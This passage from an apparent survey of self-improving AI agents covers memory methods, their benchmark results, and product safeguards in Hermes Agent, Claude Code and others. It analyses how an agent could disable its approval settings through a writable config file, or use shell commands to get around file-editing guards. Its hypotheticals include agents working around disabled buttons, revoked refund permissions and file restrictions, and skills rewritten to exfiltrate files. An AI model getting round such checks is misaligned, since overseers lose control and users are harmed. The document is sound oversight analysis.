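Different office tasks on websites share many short routines. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that extracts these routines from its own past runs. Each stored workflow has a description of its goal and a series of steps, each with a page description, the reasoning and the action. The extraction prompt includes an instruction to replace specific details with placeholders. After buying dry cat food, for example, the agent might store a workflow for finding any product on that site.

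When no worked examples are available, the method runs as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task with its current memory.
2. A language model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded.
3. If the verdict is success, the agent extracts workflows from the record and adds them to its memory. If not, it adds nothing.
4. The agent begins the next task with the updated memory.

In symbols:

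$$M_{t+1} = \begin{cases} M_t + I(e_t) & \text{if } L_{\text{eval}}(e_t) = 1 \\ M_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory before task $t$, $e_t$ is the record of the attempt, $L_{\text{eval}}$ is the judge's verdict and $I$ is the extraction step. The judge assesses only whether the attempt worked, so the formula has no term corresponding to $c_t$, the evidence of safety and authorisation.

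The method keeps a separate collection of workflows for each website, so each collection stays small and mostly relevant. It gives the agent the workflows for the site it is working on, without searching its memory.

Wang, Mao and colleagues tested their agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. With GPT-4, their agent solved 35.5% of the tasks, while the best earlier agent without human help solved 23.5%. Their agent also did slightly better than a system with 14 workflows written by human experts, which solved 33.0%. The earlier agent had read each page in two formats. When the researchers restricted it to the single format their own agent used, it solved 15.0%, which is 20.5 points below their agent.

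Some of the gain probably comes from repetition. Many WebArena tasks come from shared templates, so a workflow from one task can almost solve others from the same template. The researchers therefore ran a second test with only one task per template. The agent with workflows solved 33.2% and the same-format baseline 20.5%, which reduces the advantage to 12.7 points. The smaller set also gave the agent fewer tasks to learn from, so repetition may not explain the whole drop. On the map site, most of the improvement came within the first 40 tasks. By then the agent had learned to find a place by name, and it later extended that workflow to look up a place's zip code.

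### ReasoningBank

Agent Workflow Memory learns nothing from an attempt that its judge marks as a failure. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps lessons from both successes and failures. Each memory item has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of content. After a task, a language model judges the outcome without seeing the correct answer. The agent then extracts a strategy worth repeating from a success, or a mistake to avoid from a failure, and adds these items to its memory. Before the next task, the scaffold compares embeddings to find the most similar past experiences and adds their items to the agent's instructions.

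Ouyang and colleagues tested their method and Agent Workflow Memory on WebArena, without the map site, using three newer models:

| Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

ReasoningBank raised the score of every model in the table, by between 4.6 and 8.3 points. On SWE-bench Verified it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 34.2% to 38.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0% to 57.4%. Agent Workflow Memory, which had added at least 12 points to GPT-4, now added 3.6 points to one model and 0.9 to another, and slightly lowered the third's score. Newer models may already be able to carry out most of the routines that GPT-4 had to write down. Ouyang and colleagues may also have tuned the older method less carefully than their own. Either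 way, a gain measured with one model is weak evidence of the gain with its successor, and all the models in the table are now well behind the best.

On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Agent Workflow Memory's score fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when the researchers gave it failed attempts as well, as one would expect of a method that turns each record into a routine to follow.

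The same shopping tasks help to separate the effect of memory from that of extra computation, which were hard to tell apart in the results for agents that rewrite their own code. Without memory, making five attempts at each task and keeping the best raised the score only from 39.0% to 42.2%, while a single attempt with ReasoningBank reached 49.7%. The comparison leaves out the computation used to judge attempts and write memory items, but computation alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large. Extra computation can also improve the memory. When the agent made five attempts at each task and compared them before writing its lessons, a randomly chosen attempt succeeded 53.0% of the time.

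The judge's verdicts, on which the lessons were based, were right for only 72.7% of the shopping attempts. Ouyang and colleagues tested how much this mattered by replacing the verdicts with correct labels and flipping a chosen share of them. Performance hardly changed between 70% and 90% accuracy, though it was best with no errors. The model can presumably ignore a lesson that doesn't fit the current page. But average performance across a benchmark could stay steady even if a few lessons were very bad.

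### How a true memory can mislead

Suppose an agent that helps to run an online shop has to cancel an order, and the Cancel button is greyed out because the payment hasn't cleared. The agent tries a few things and finds that changing the order's status to "On hold" makes the button work. It cancels the order, the judge marks the attempt as a success, and the agent writes an item in the ReasoningBank format:

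> Title: Activating the Cancel button
>
> Description: For orders that cannot be cancelled because the button is greyed out.
>
> Content: Set the order's status to "On hold" and save. The button then becomes active.

A month later another customer wants to cancel. The button is greyed out again, this time because the parcel has left the warehouse. The new task closely resembles the old one, so the scaffold retrieves the item. The agent puts the order on hold and cancels it, and the shop's software refunds the customer for goods that have already shipped.

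The item was accurate when the agent wrote it, but it recorded what had worked without recording why the button was inactive. The embedding search then matched the tasks by their wording rather than their circumstances. The judge may also miss the mistake. Given a request to cancel and a page that now reads "Cancelled", it could mark this attempt as a success too, and the agent would store the same advice again.

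### Agentic Context Engineering

If an agent's memory only grows, it will eventually need condensing, and a language model can destroy the memory in the process. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this *context collapse* and describes a case in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which the model rewrites its whole memory after each task. (This Zhang and Hu are not the pair behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.) At step 60 of one run, the memory contained 18,282 tokens (words and word fragments), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% scored by an agent with no memory.

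The paper's own method, ACE, avoids this problem by never letting the model rewrite the whole memory at once. The memory is a "playbook" of short, separate entries. Each entry has an identifier, a piece of advice, and counters for how often the agent has marked it helpful or harmful. Three copies of the same model maintain the playbook. The *Generator* attempts the task and notes which entries helped or misled it, the *Reflector* draws lessons from the attempt, and the *Curator* turns those lessons into a few new or revised entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook, and a further step uses embeddings to find and remove duplicates.

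ACE doesn't need a separate judge. During learning, the Reflector can use the correct answers if somebody provides them, and otherwise it relies on signals from the task, such as whether the agent's code ran. The counters are only as reliable as those signals. In the shop example, the agent would probably have marked the entry about the Cancel button as helpful after the mistaken refund.

The agent normally reads the whole playbook. In *Retrieval over ACE Playbooks* (2026), the ACE team tested fetching only the most relevant entries, which cut the number of tokens by over 98% but preserved just 59% to 65% of the gain. More aggressive filtering hurt the best playbooks most, possibly because their entries depend on one another.

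The main test was AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps such as email. All the figures below are for agents using the model DeepSeek-V3.1. Each figure is the average of four scores, one for tasks and one for whole scenarios at each of two difficulty levels.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 42.4% |
| Playbook from training tasks, with correct answers | 59.4% |
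| Playbook from training tasks, without correct answers | 57.2% |
| Playbook built during the test, starting empty | 56.1% |
| Playbook built during the test, starting from training tasks | 59.5% |

In the versions that learn during the test, the agent attempts each task before learning from it, so what it learns from a task can't raise its score on that task. A gain of 14 to 17 points is large, and the agent achieved most of it without seeing a correct answer. Much of the gain also seems to come simply from accumulating entries, since ACE still scored 55.1% without a separate Reflector and with only one pass through the training tasks.

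ACE's results on financial tasks show how much it depends on feedback. In one benchmark, the agent must choose the correct label, out of 139, for items in financial reports. When ACE learned during the test without access to the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. A wrong label doesn't produce an error message, so the Reflector had to rely mostly on the model's own judgment. On a second benchmark, which involves calculating with financial formulas, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 78.5% under the same conditions. Even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the Reflector's lessons, the agent did worse than the plain model only if every update was adversarial.

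### Agents that meet each task once

*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, tests ACE in harder conditions. The agent encounters each task only once, as it would in a job where actions have lasting consequences and can't always be retried. What it learns can help only with later, different tasks.

Hu first tests whether the optimizer can learn too. In ACE, the Reflector and Curator update the agent's playbook but keep no memory of their own between tasks. Hu built two variants in which the optimizer also has a lasting memory, and prepared one of them through retries on other tasks. This changes the update rule, and changes of this kind would have to work for improvement to become recursive in the strict sense. On AppWorld, neither variant reliably did better than the corresponding version without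 optimizer memory. In an experiment with a smaller model, the optimizer with memory produced a much larger playbook, and the agent performed worse.

AppWorld should suit any method of this kind, because its tasks are related and often use the same app interfaces. Hu thinks this favours memory in the agent itself, leaving the optimizer little to add. The next test was Toolathlon, a harder benchmark whose tasks have less in common. Even ordinary ACE didn't consistently outperform agents that didn't learn there.

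This leaves open whether an optimizer can learn to optimize. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that evolves its own procedures for building a memory, whereas ACE follows a fixed one. The system reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts, and its memories ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. It could practise on a set of training tasks, which Hu's agents mostly could not. But practice alone can't explain the different results, because one of Hu's variants also had retries beforehand. The two optimizers also differ in what they can change. Hu's remembers past episodes, while this one rewrites the procedure itself.

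The Toolathlon result could have had several causes, so Hu built an automated workflow to investigate why agents failed. It examined the benchmark's internal files and the logs of attempts for 74 tasks. It reported problems with the benchmark in all 74, and in 35 it also reported agent mistakes that the evidence supported. Hu had picked tasks that agents often failed, so these figures don't show what share of all Toolathlon tasks is faulty.

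They do show why an agent can learn the wrong lesson from a failed score. Suppose a grader rejects a correct answer because it expects a different date format. An agent that trusts the score will look for an error in its own reasoning, find something plausible and store a lesson that steers it away from the correct answer. Methods for long tasks are particularly vulnerable to this because, as Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes*, they increasingly rely on a language model to diagnose what went wrong. ReasoningBank's tolerance for wrong verdicts may not carry over, because its simulated errors were random, whereas a faulty grader makes the same error every time and reinforces the same false lesson.

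### Telling improvement from accumulation

According to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, an agent has improved only if it reuses what it stored and then does better than before the update, so a growing memory alone does not show improvement. The survey recommends comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy under matched conditions, on tasks the updated agent did not learn from, and reporting what got worse as well as what got better.

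The evidence that memory helps is fairly good where tasks resemble one another. Voyager did worse without its skill library, and removing the library is the most direct test of its value. ACE built playbooks on training tasks and improved scores on separate test tasks. Agent Workflow Memory still helped GPT-4 after tasks from the same template were removed, but it did little or nothing for two of the three newer models. The gains are doubtful when tasks vary widely, as on Toolathlon, or when the agent can't tell whether it succeeded.

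There is less evidence on long-term use. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, point out that most published gains come from optimizing an agent once against a fixed benchmark. This doesn't show whether a second round of learning, on new tasks, would add to the first or undo some of it. Agent builders also seem to find automatic learning hard to set up. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, found that only 9% of the agents they surveyed used any automated optimization. They attribute this to choices that engineers have to make before the learning starts, often without noticing, about which parts the optimizer may edit and what evidence it should see at each update.

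### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmark tasks have fixed goals and known tests of success, whereas users leave things out, change their minds and sometimes fail to notice an error for weeks. Ouyang and colleagues could calculate that their judge was right 72.7% of the time because they could compare its verdicts with the correct ones from WebArena. In ordinary use there are no correct verdicts to compare against, so nobody would know whether the agent was learning from an accurate judge.

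Mistakes in these experiments also do little harm. Reflexion resets the environment after each failed attempt, and the apps in AppWorld are simulations. Even Hu's agents, which got no second attempt, couldn't refund a real customer or delete a real file. A success rate counts unfinished tasks and irreversible mistakes equally as failures, so the score wouldn't change if a memory led an agent to do something irreversible in a few tasks it would otherwise have left unfinished. Measuring harm requires other tests, such as those in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that memories of harmless tasks made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests.

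The agent's permissions don't change during these experiments either. In the formal description of ReasoningBank, the memory grows from task to task while the set of available actions stays fixed. In a company, a manager might let the shop agent issue refunds in December and withdraw that permission in January. The workflows it learned in December would still be in its memory, and the scaffold would still retrieve them whenever a customer asked for money back. The agent might stop and ask, or it might look for another way to issue the refund. A WebArena or AppWorld score doesn't show which it would do.

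## How self-improvement works in products now in use

The makers of commercial and open-source agents publish documentation on what an agent may change about itself, who has to approve a change and how to reverse it. This documentation is good evidence of a product's design, because customers follow it when they set the product up, but much weaker evidence of what happens in use. The documentation discussed here contains no figures for how often a limit fails or how many people switch on an optional approval step, and the independent tests are few and small.

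In all the products below, the documented changes are to text and files around the model, and the model's weights do not change. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool, goes further and retrains its model on users' reactions, which the next section covers.

### Skills that Hermes Agent writes for itself

Hermes Agent is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer or server and takes requests through a terminal or a messaging app such as Telegram. Its maker, Nous Research, advertises it as self-improving, with a "closed learning loop" (*Hermes Agent*). Morishige (2026) checked the code in June to see what that phrase refers to and found that the agent mainly accumulates skills (*I tried reading Hermes Agent's self-improving from the code*).

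Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* lists who writes each of several text files that shape the agent. The user writes SOUL.md, which sets the agent's personality, and AGENTS.md, which holds a project's instructions. The agent writes USER.md, its notes on the user, and MEMORY.md, its notes on everything else. The scaffold copies both sets of notes into the agent's instructions only when a session starts, so a note saved mid-session is in the file immediately but doesn't become a standing instruction until the next session. This delay saves computation and is unrelated to safety.

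Longer procedures become skills, which are folders containing a file called SKILL.md with a name, a short description and written instructions. A skill's folder may also hold reference documents and scripts. The agent normally sees only the names and descriptions, and loads the full text when a task seems to need it.

According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent can create a skill, patch a few lines of it, rewrite it completely or delete it. Under its standing instructions, it should save a skill when it has worked out a procedure with several steps, found a way past errors, or been corrected by the user. The episode with the test database would qualify. A skill should state a general rule with a brief reason and leave out the story of the incident. This is sensible advice, since the misleading memory about the Cancel button in the previous section lacked such a reason. But the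 automatic format check looks for problems such as excessive length, and it only issues warnings.

The agent can also learn without being asked. Roughly every ten turns, a background copy of the agent reviews the recent conversation for lessons. It may edit any skill, including ones the user wrote or downloaded, so that each lesson goes into the skill that governs the task. But Hermes treats an edited download as the user's own version and stops updating it. If the original author later fixes a security flaw, the user won't get the fix without forcing the update.

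CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills* reports a small independent test of Hermes running on the open-weight model qwen3-coder:30b. The tester gave the agent a machine-learning script that crashed on messy data. The agent repaired the script in 14 tool calls and then saved a skill on cleaning data, although the prompt hadn't mentioned skills. The feature evidently worked in this run, but the tester didn't try the skill on a second task, so the test doesn't show whether the skill helps. The script also measured accuracy on the same data it had used for training, so its perfect score was poor evidence that the procedure was worth saving.

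### Approving and reversing the changes

By default, Hermes lets the agent write skills without approval, including during background reviews. If the user turns on `write_approval`, Hermes holds each proposed change until the user approves or rejects it, and can show the exact lines that would change. Nous Research suggests the setting for secure environments and for small models that misjudge what they have learned. Memory has a similar approval setting, which according to Nous Research also holds notes written outside the interactive terminal.

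The approval gate supplies part of $c_t$, the first section's notation for the evidence that somebody has authorised a change. With the gate off, the agent can usually make a change if it estimates that the change is useful. Hermes also has a separate setting that scans agent-written skills for dangerous patterns without asking a person.

An agent that saves a skill after every difficult task soon has dozens that overlap. Hermes deals with this through a maintenance process called the Curator, which runs about once a week when the agent has been idle for two hours. It marks unused skills as stale and later archives them. Nous Research's *Curator* gives the waiting times for these two steps as 14 and 30 days in one place and 30 and 90 days in another. CodeCut's installation used the longer times.

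The Curator can also have a model merge overlapping skills, but this is off by default. When CodeCut planted three near-duplicates of the data-cleaning skill and asked for a preview, the Curator proposed merging all three into the original. Merging could cause the kind of context collapse seen in Dynamic Cheatsheet, but Hermes backs up the skill library first.

Hermes has thorough provisions for undoing changes. A ledger records whether the user, the agent or a background process made each change, and keeps the earlier text, so a user can reverse a single edit months later without affecting the others. The Curator never deletes a skill automatically. However, if Hermes fails to write a ledger entry, the edit still goes ahead, and the ledger only helps users who notice that something is wrong.

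Pinning a skill stops the agent from deleting it and the Curator from archiving it, but the agent can still rewrite its contents. Nous Research nevertheless recommends pinning to users who want to protect a skill "from ever being touched". A user who pins a procedure for issuing refunds could later find different instructions under the same name.

Defaults also change quickly. In the June version that Morishige read, the Curator could archive the skills that came with Hermes unless the user objected. According to the current documentation, the user has to switch this on.

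### Skills from repositories and shared folders

A software project can include skills in its repository. An agent that followed them automatically would take instructions from anyone whose code the user had downloaded. Hermes ignores these skills until the user runs a command to trust the repository. The user's decision also applies to scheduled jobs, which can't mark a repository as trusted.

The user makes this decision once, but a repository's contents can change every time the user downloads the latest version. So Hermes also scans each project skill before making it available, and again whenever the text changes. If the scanner finds, for example, a command that sends passwords elsewhere, it quarantines the skill so the agent can't load it.

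The same scanner checks skills from public collections. Morishige found that its rules depend on a skill's source. A skill from OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face or NVIDIA could be installed with a "caution" verdict, while one from an unknown author had to be rated safe. The user can override a caution verdict but not a "dangerous" one. Morishige also found that the scanner looks for invisible characters, which an attacker could use to hide instructions from a human reader.

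This kind of scanner is best at recognising known tricks. It would probably let through the shop agent's advice to put an order on hold, because the advice contains no suspicious command.

Hermes can also use skills from folders outside its own, such as a folder shared by a team. Nous Research warns that these folders are "not a write-protection boundary". If the Hermes process has permission to write to the folder, the agent can change or delete the skills there, and every colleague's agent that reads the folder will get the changes. A team can prevent this by making the folder read-only through the operating system, which enforces the limit regardless of what the agent has learned.

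### When the agent can reach its own settings

Learning a skill can give the agent's programs more access. Hermes normally removes many passwords and access keys from the environment in which those programs run. But a skill can list the keys it needs, and according to Nous Research's *Security*, Hermes passes them through automatically when the agent loads the skill. The agent can write skills, so it can presumably write that list too. Nous Research does withhold the keys that Hermes itself depends on, but it mentions no different treatment for skills the agent wrote. In Zhang and Zhang's terms, a change that appears to add only competence could also add some authority.

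The approval settings are more exposed. They are stored in `config.yaml`, along with the list of commands the user has permanently allowed. Hermes prevents the agent's file-editing tools from writing to its stored credentials, but Nous Research lists `config.yaml` among the files that "stay writable". Changes to the command-approval settings take effect immediately, so under the documented rules an agent could turn off the approvals meant to restrain it, though none of the sources here reports that one has.

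A user can confine Hermes's file-editing tools to chosen folders. But the agent's terminal runs under the same operating-system account as Hermes, so a shell command can overwrite files that the editing tools are blocked from changing. Nous Research calls these guards "not a hard boundary".

Some limits are firmer. Hermes refuses a short list of catastrophic commands, such as wiping the disk, even if the user has switched off every approval. By default, a second model reviews other risky commands, approving the harmless ones, rejecting the dangerous ones and referring doubtful cases to the user. If the user runs the agent's commands in a container, a sealed-off environment, Hermes skips most command checks, on the grounds that a destructive command can't harm the computer outside. But if the user has passed a key into the container, any program there can read it and send it away. Morishige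 describes a stricter arrangement using NVIDIA's OpenShell, in which a policy lists the network addresses that each program may contact and a new skill can't add to the list.

Hermes can also turn past approvals into lasting permissions. On request, it searches the last 90 days for commands the user has approved at least twice and proposes adding them to the permanent list. Nothing changes until the user selects a proposal, and Hermes never proposes certain destructive commands, however often the user has approved them. This exclusion resembles Zhang and Zhang's effect ceiling, but it applies only to the proposals. A user can still add a recursive delete to the list by answering "always" when Hermes asks about one.

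### Dreaming in Claude Managed Agents

Companies use Claude Managed Agents, a hosted service, to build agents with Anthropic's models. An agent's memory is a *store*, a collection of text documents that appears as a folder in its sandbox. The agent reads and edits these documents with its ordinary file tools.

According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a developer can attach up to eight memory stores when a session begins and make any of them read-only. The filesystem enforces this, so an agent can't write to a read-only store even if it decides it has a good reason to. Stores are writable by default, and an agent's notes take effect without review unless the developer builds a review step. Several sessions can share a store, so one agent's note may soon guide others. The service keeps old versions of each document for at least 30 days. There is no restore button, but a developer can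 retrieve an old version and write it back.

Notes written one at a time tend to accumulate duplicates and contradictions. In May, Anthropic introduced *dreaming*, a process that reorganises an agent's memory between sessions. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes the current version, which is still a research preview:

1. The developer selects a memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions.
2. The service makes a copy of the store.
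3. A model reads the copy and the records of the sessions. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds patterns it has found.
4. The developer inspects the new store and either attaches it to future sessions or discards it.

The original store, unlike the memory in Dynamic Cheatsheet, never changes, so the developer can keep using it if a dream goes badly. The developer can also read the record of the dream to see which material the model used.

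People don't have to check the results of dreaming. Anthropic's launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), described it as a scheduled process that could update memory automatically or wait for review. Under the current design, a developer's program could attach each new memory store as soon as it was ready. Careful review would take time, since a store can hold up to 10,000 documents and a dream may rearrange many of them at once. Developers can give the dreaming model general guidance, such as a topic to focus on, but Anthropic says instructions to change a particular sentence usually have no effect, so anyone who finds a bad entry has to correct it directly.

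Because dreaming compares many sessions, it can find mistakes that no single agent would recognise. For the same reason, it can also put a false lesson from a few sessions into a memory that all of a company's agents read.

Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold when agents used dreaming in tests run by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks, the starting rate or the definition of completion. Completion can't exceed 100%, so the agents must have completed at most about one task in six beforehand. Removing one or two obstacles that had blocked most of the work could produce such a gain. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes another customer who said that memory had made document verification 30% faster, also without details of the test.

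Harvey's agents remembered "filetype workarounds", among other things. Many workarounds are harmless, such as converting a document to a format that a tool can open. But an agent may also store a way to open a file despite a restriction, and scoring agents by completion rate would reward both kinds of workaround.

### OpenClaw's editable identity

OpenClaw is another open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), a user's account from February, describes seven text files that shape the agent, including files for its identity, its long-term memory and its character (this last file is called "soul"). The agent also keeps a folder of daily notes, and it updates all of these files itself.

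The user once noticed the agent repeating the same attempts while fixing a script and told it to take notes on what it had tried. The agent saved a new instruction in its memory to do this whenever it was debugging, and afterwards it mostly did. It had also written a long profile of the user, including a "strategic decision filter" that nobody had dictated. The user looked for the profile out of curiosity and thought it seemed accurate. The account doesn't mention the agent having to ask before editing these files.

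Most of the soul file was still the standard text. When the user asked why, the agent replied that it hadn't had enough experience to rewrite the fundamentals. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence, but the exchange suggests that the agent could have changed the text and chose not to. Hermes assigns the equivalent file to the user. MJ Rathbun, an agent whose dispute with a software maintainer is discussed later, also ran on OpenClaw.

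The user had installed OpenClaw on a separate small computer instead of a work laptop. This limits the damage the agent can do to local files, but does less to protect the email and messaging accounts that people connect to it.

### Claude Code and its protected files

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, separates what the agent remembers from what the software permits. Project instructions are in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the user normally writes but can ask the agent to edit. The agent also keeps its own notes through a feature called auto memory, which is on by default for sessions on the user's computer. It saves information such as corrections, preferences and project deadlines without asking each time. The notes are ordinary text files that the user can read, change or delete.

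Claude Code treats both kinds of file as context, so the agent usually follows them but can fail to. According to Anthropic, the software itself enforces permission rules, and nothing in CLAUDE.md can change what it allows. If a user writes "never push to the main branch" in CLAUDE.md, the agent will try to comply, but if the user makes it a deny rule, Claude Code will block the command. A limit that the user only mentions in conversation is the least durable, because the software may drop that message when it condenses a long session.

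The agent's own settings are in a folder called `.claude`, one of a few protected locations. Anthropic requires some kind of review for every write to these locations, except in a mode that bypasses permissions, but the reviewer no longer has to be a person. Anthropic says that in recent versions, terminal sessions normally start in "auto mode", in which a second model, the classifier, reviews risky actions in place of the user. In this mode, an edit to the agent's settings goes to the classifier even if the user has a rule that would otherwise allow it.

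The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the output of the agent's tools, so a malicious web page can't pass text to it directly. But the classifier also receives CLAUDE.md, which holds the project's instructions. If a line from the web page ended up in that file, both the agent and the classifier would receive it. This is an example of the danger from stored text that Chen and colleagues describe.

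Other rules make it harder for an agent to expand what it can do. A project's settings file can't start a session in auto mode or with permissions bypassed. The classifier trusts the remote repositories that the user had set up by the time the session began, but not any that the agent adds later. By default, it also blocks the agent from altering its session records, which people would need to reconstruct what the agent had done.

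Bypass mode removes most of these protections, though deny rules still apply. Anthropic warns that the agent can then edit `.claude` without prompting the user. It recommends the mode only inside isolated environments, and administrators can disable it.

### The products compared

| Product | What the agent can change | Approval by default | What is protected | How to undo a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
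| Hermes Agent | Memory and skills, including skills written by others | None for memory and skills; a model or the user reviews risky commands | Credentials, against the file tools; catastrophic commands; project skills need trust and a scan | Reverse one edit from the ledger, or restore a backup or archived skill |
| Claude Managed Agents | Any memory store attached with write access | None for notes; the developer chooses whether to review dreams | Read-only stores; the original store during a dream | Write back an old version, or keep the store from before the dream |
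| OpenClaw | Identity, character, instruction and memory files | None mentioned in the user's account | Depends on the machine and accounts the user provides | Edit the text files by hand |
| Claude Code | Its own notes; CLAUDE.md when asked | None for its notes; in auto mode, a classifier for protected files | Settings and repository data, except in bypass mode; deny rules in every mode | Edit or delete the notes; restore shared files from version control |

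All four products let the agent write ordinary memories without asking. This is understandable, because people would tire of approving every small note, and a note such as "start the database first" can't do much harm. Skills matter more because they may contain programs as well as advice, and a user who has approved one version may not know that the agent now follows another.

### The consent gap

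Hermes and Claude Code use the same format for skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and later released as an open standard. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts several dozen products that have adopted it, including OpenAI's Codex. The standard specifies how to package a skill, but what the skill may access depends on the product. The same file can run inside a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service but with all of the user's privileges in Claude Code, unless the user turns on its isolation features.

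Suppose a user installs and approves a skill accurately described as extracting text and tables from PDF files. The skill's folder contains a script that does the extraction, and its instructions tell the agent to run the script. The script can also read other files, download a program and open a network connection. In the systems that Li and colleagues examined, the user's one approval allows all of this without further prompts. They call the difference between what the user agreed to and what the skill can do a *consent gap*. In December 2025, security researchers exploited this gap to run working ransomware from a skill.

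After approval, a skill can move further from what the user agreed to. The author may publish a new version, or the script may download a program that somebody has since replaced. In a self-improving product, the agent may also rewrite the skill. To extract tables more accurately, the background review in Hermes could patch the skill's instructions to upload each document to a remote service. The name and description would still be true, but the user's confidential files would now leave the computer.

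A ChatGPT plugin, the extension format that OpenAI withdrew in 2024, had to declare the operations it could perform and couldn't perform any others. A skill makes no binding declaration, and Li and colleagues argue that this makes even a good sandbox hard to judge, because nobody can compare what it allows with what the skill needs. With a separate declaration, the software could also check each edit against it, letting an agent improve the wording of a skill freely and asking the user again only when the skill needed a new network address or password.

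Scanning is a partial substitute. One study that Li and colleagues cite examined 42,447 published skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. An attack in February 2026 compromised at least 1,184 skills in a major marketplace, and another in July passed 1.7 million installations before anyone stopped it. These figures show how much can get through when marketplaces don't require a review. They cover skills that people published, sometimes with criminal intent, so they don't measure how often an agent's own edits are harmful. A scanner can check a web page or an email for instructions to the agent, but a skill consists entirely of instructions, so the scanner has to identify which ones the user would have refused.

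The `write_approval` setting in Hermes addresses the agent's own edits more directly, because it shows the user the lines that would change. The user still has to understand them. For example, someone who reads "upload the file to the extraction service" would have to realise that the old version kept the file on the computer, and notice this among the other small improvements waiting for approval.

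## A coding agent retrained on its users' reactions

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and Composer is the language model its maker trains to run that agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes how the company retrains Composer on its users' behaviour, up to several times a day. It is the fullest published account of a coding agent whose weights change through live use. "RL" is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and numerical rewards make the successful ones more likely. The new weights go to every user of the model, so one programmer's reactions in the morning can slightly change what another programmer's agent does that evening.

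SpaceX bought the company in August. It renamed the product Grok Build on November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The reports on its training all use the old name.

### The five-hour loop

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated projects. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, who gives vague instructions and changes course. Real-time RL avoids the problem by learning from real programmers. One cycle runs as follows:

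1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.
2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
3. Software converts the responses into rewards.
4. The training system uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
5. Cursor tests the new checkpoint to see whether anything has become significantly worse.
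6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle begins again.

All this takes about five hours. The company has published least about the third step. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced. He declined to describe the reward signal used to train Composer 2 when the interviewer asked about it.

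The tests in the fifth step include CursorBench, which the company built from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its median task description is only 390 characters, while the median solution changes 181 lines of code. Cursor also has tests for how a model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether those tests run in every cycle or whether a person approves each checkpoint.

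### From a reaction to a change in the weights

Cursor first used this method for Tab, a smaller model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

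$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. Below that, the model gets a higher expected reward by showing nothing. Training on the rewards moves the model's behaviour towards this threshold, so nobody has to program it in.

The training uses a result called the policy gradient theorem, which in standard notation is:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

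Here $J(\theta)$ is the model's average reward with weights $\theta$, $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the model's action and $R(s,a)$ is the reward. $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely in that situation. For each recorded action, the system calculates a change to the weights that makes the action more likely if the reward was positive or less likely if it was negative, then averages these changes.

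The condition $a\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the actions must come from the model with its current weights, which engineers call *on-policy* data. If an old checkpoint deleted unused files in 40% of clean-up requests and its successor does so in 5%, the old log contains eight times as many deletions as the successor would make. A second update from that log would keep training the model not to delete files, though it now rarely does, and would include little information about whatever behaviour replaced the deletions. Jackson and colleagues add that rewards from real users are noisy even when the data is fresh, so each update needs a large batch. Stale data would make it more likely that training pushes a behaviour past the point where it helps.

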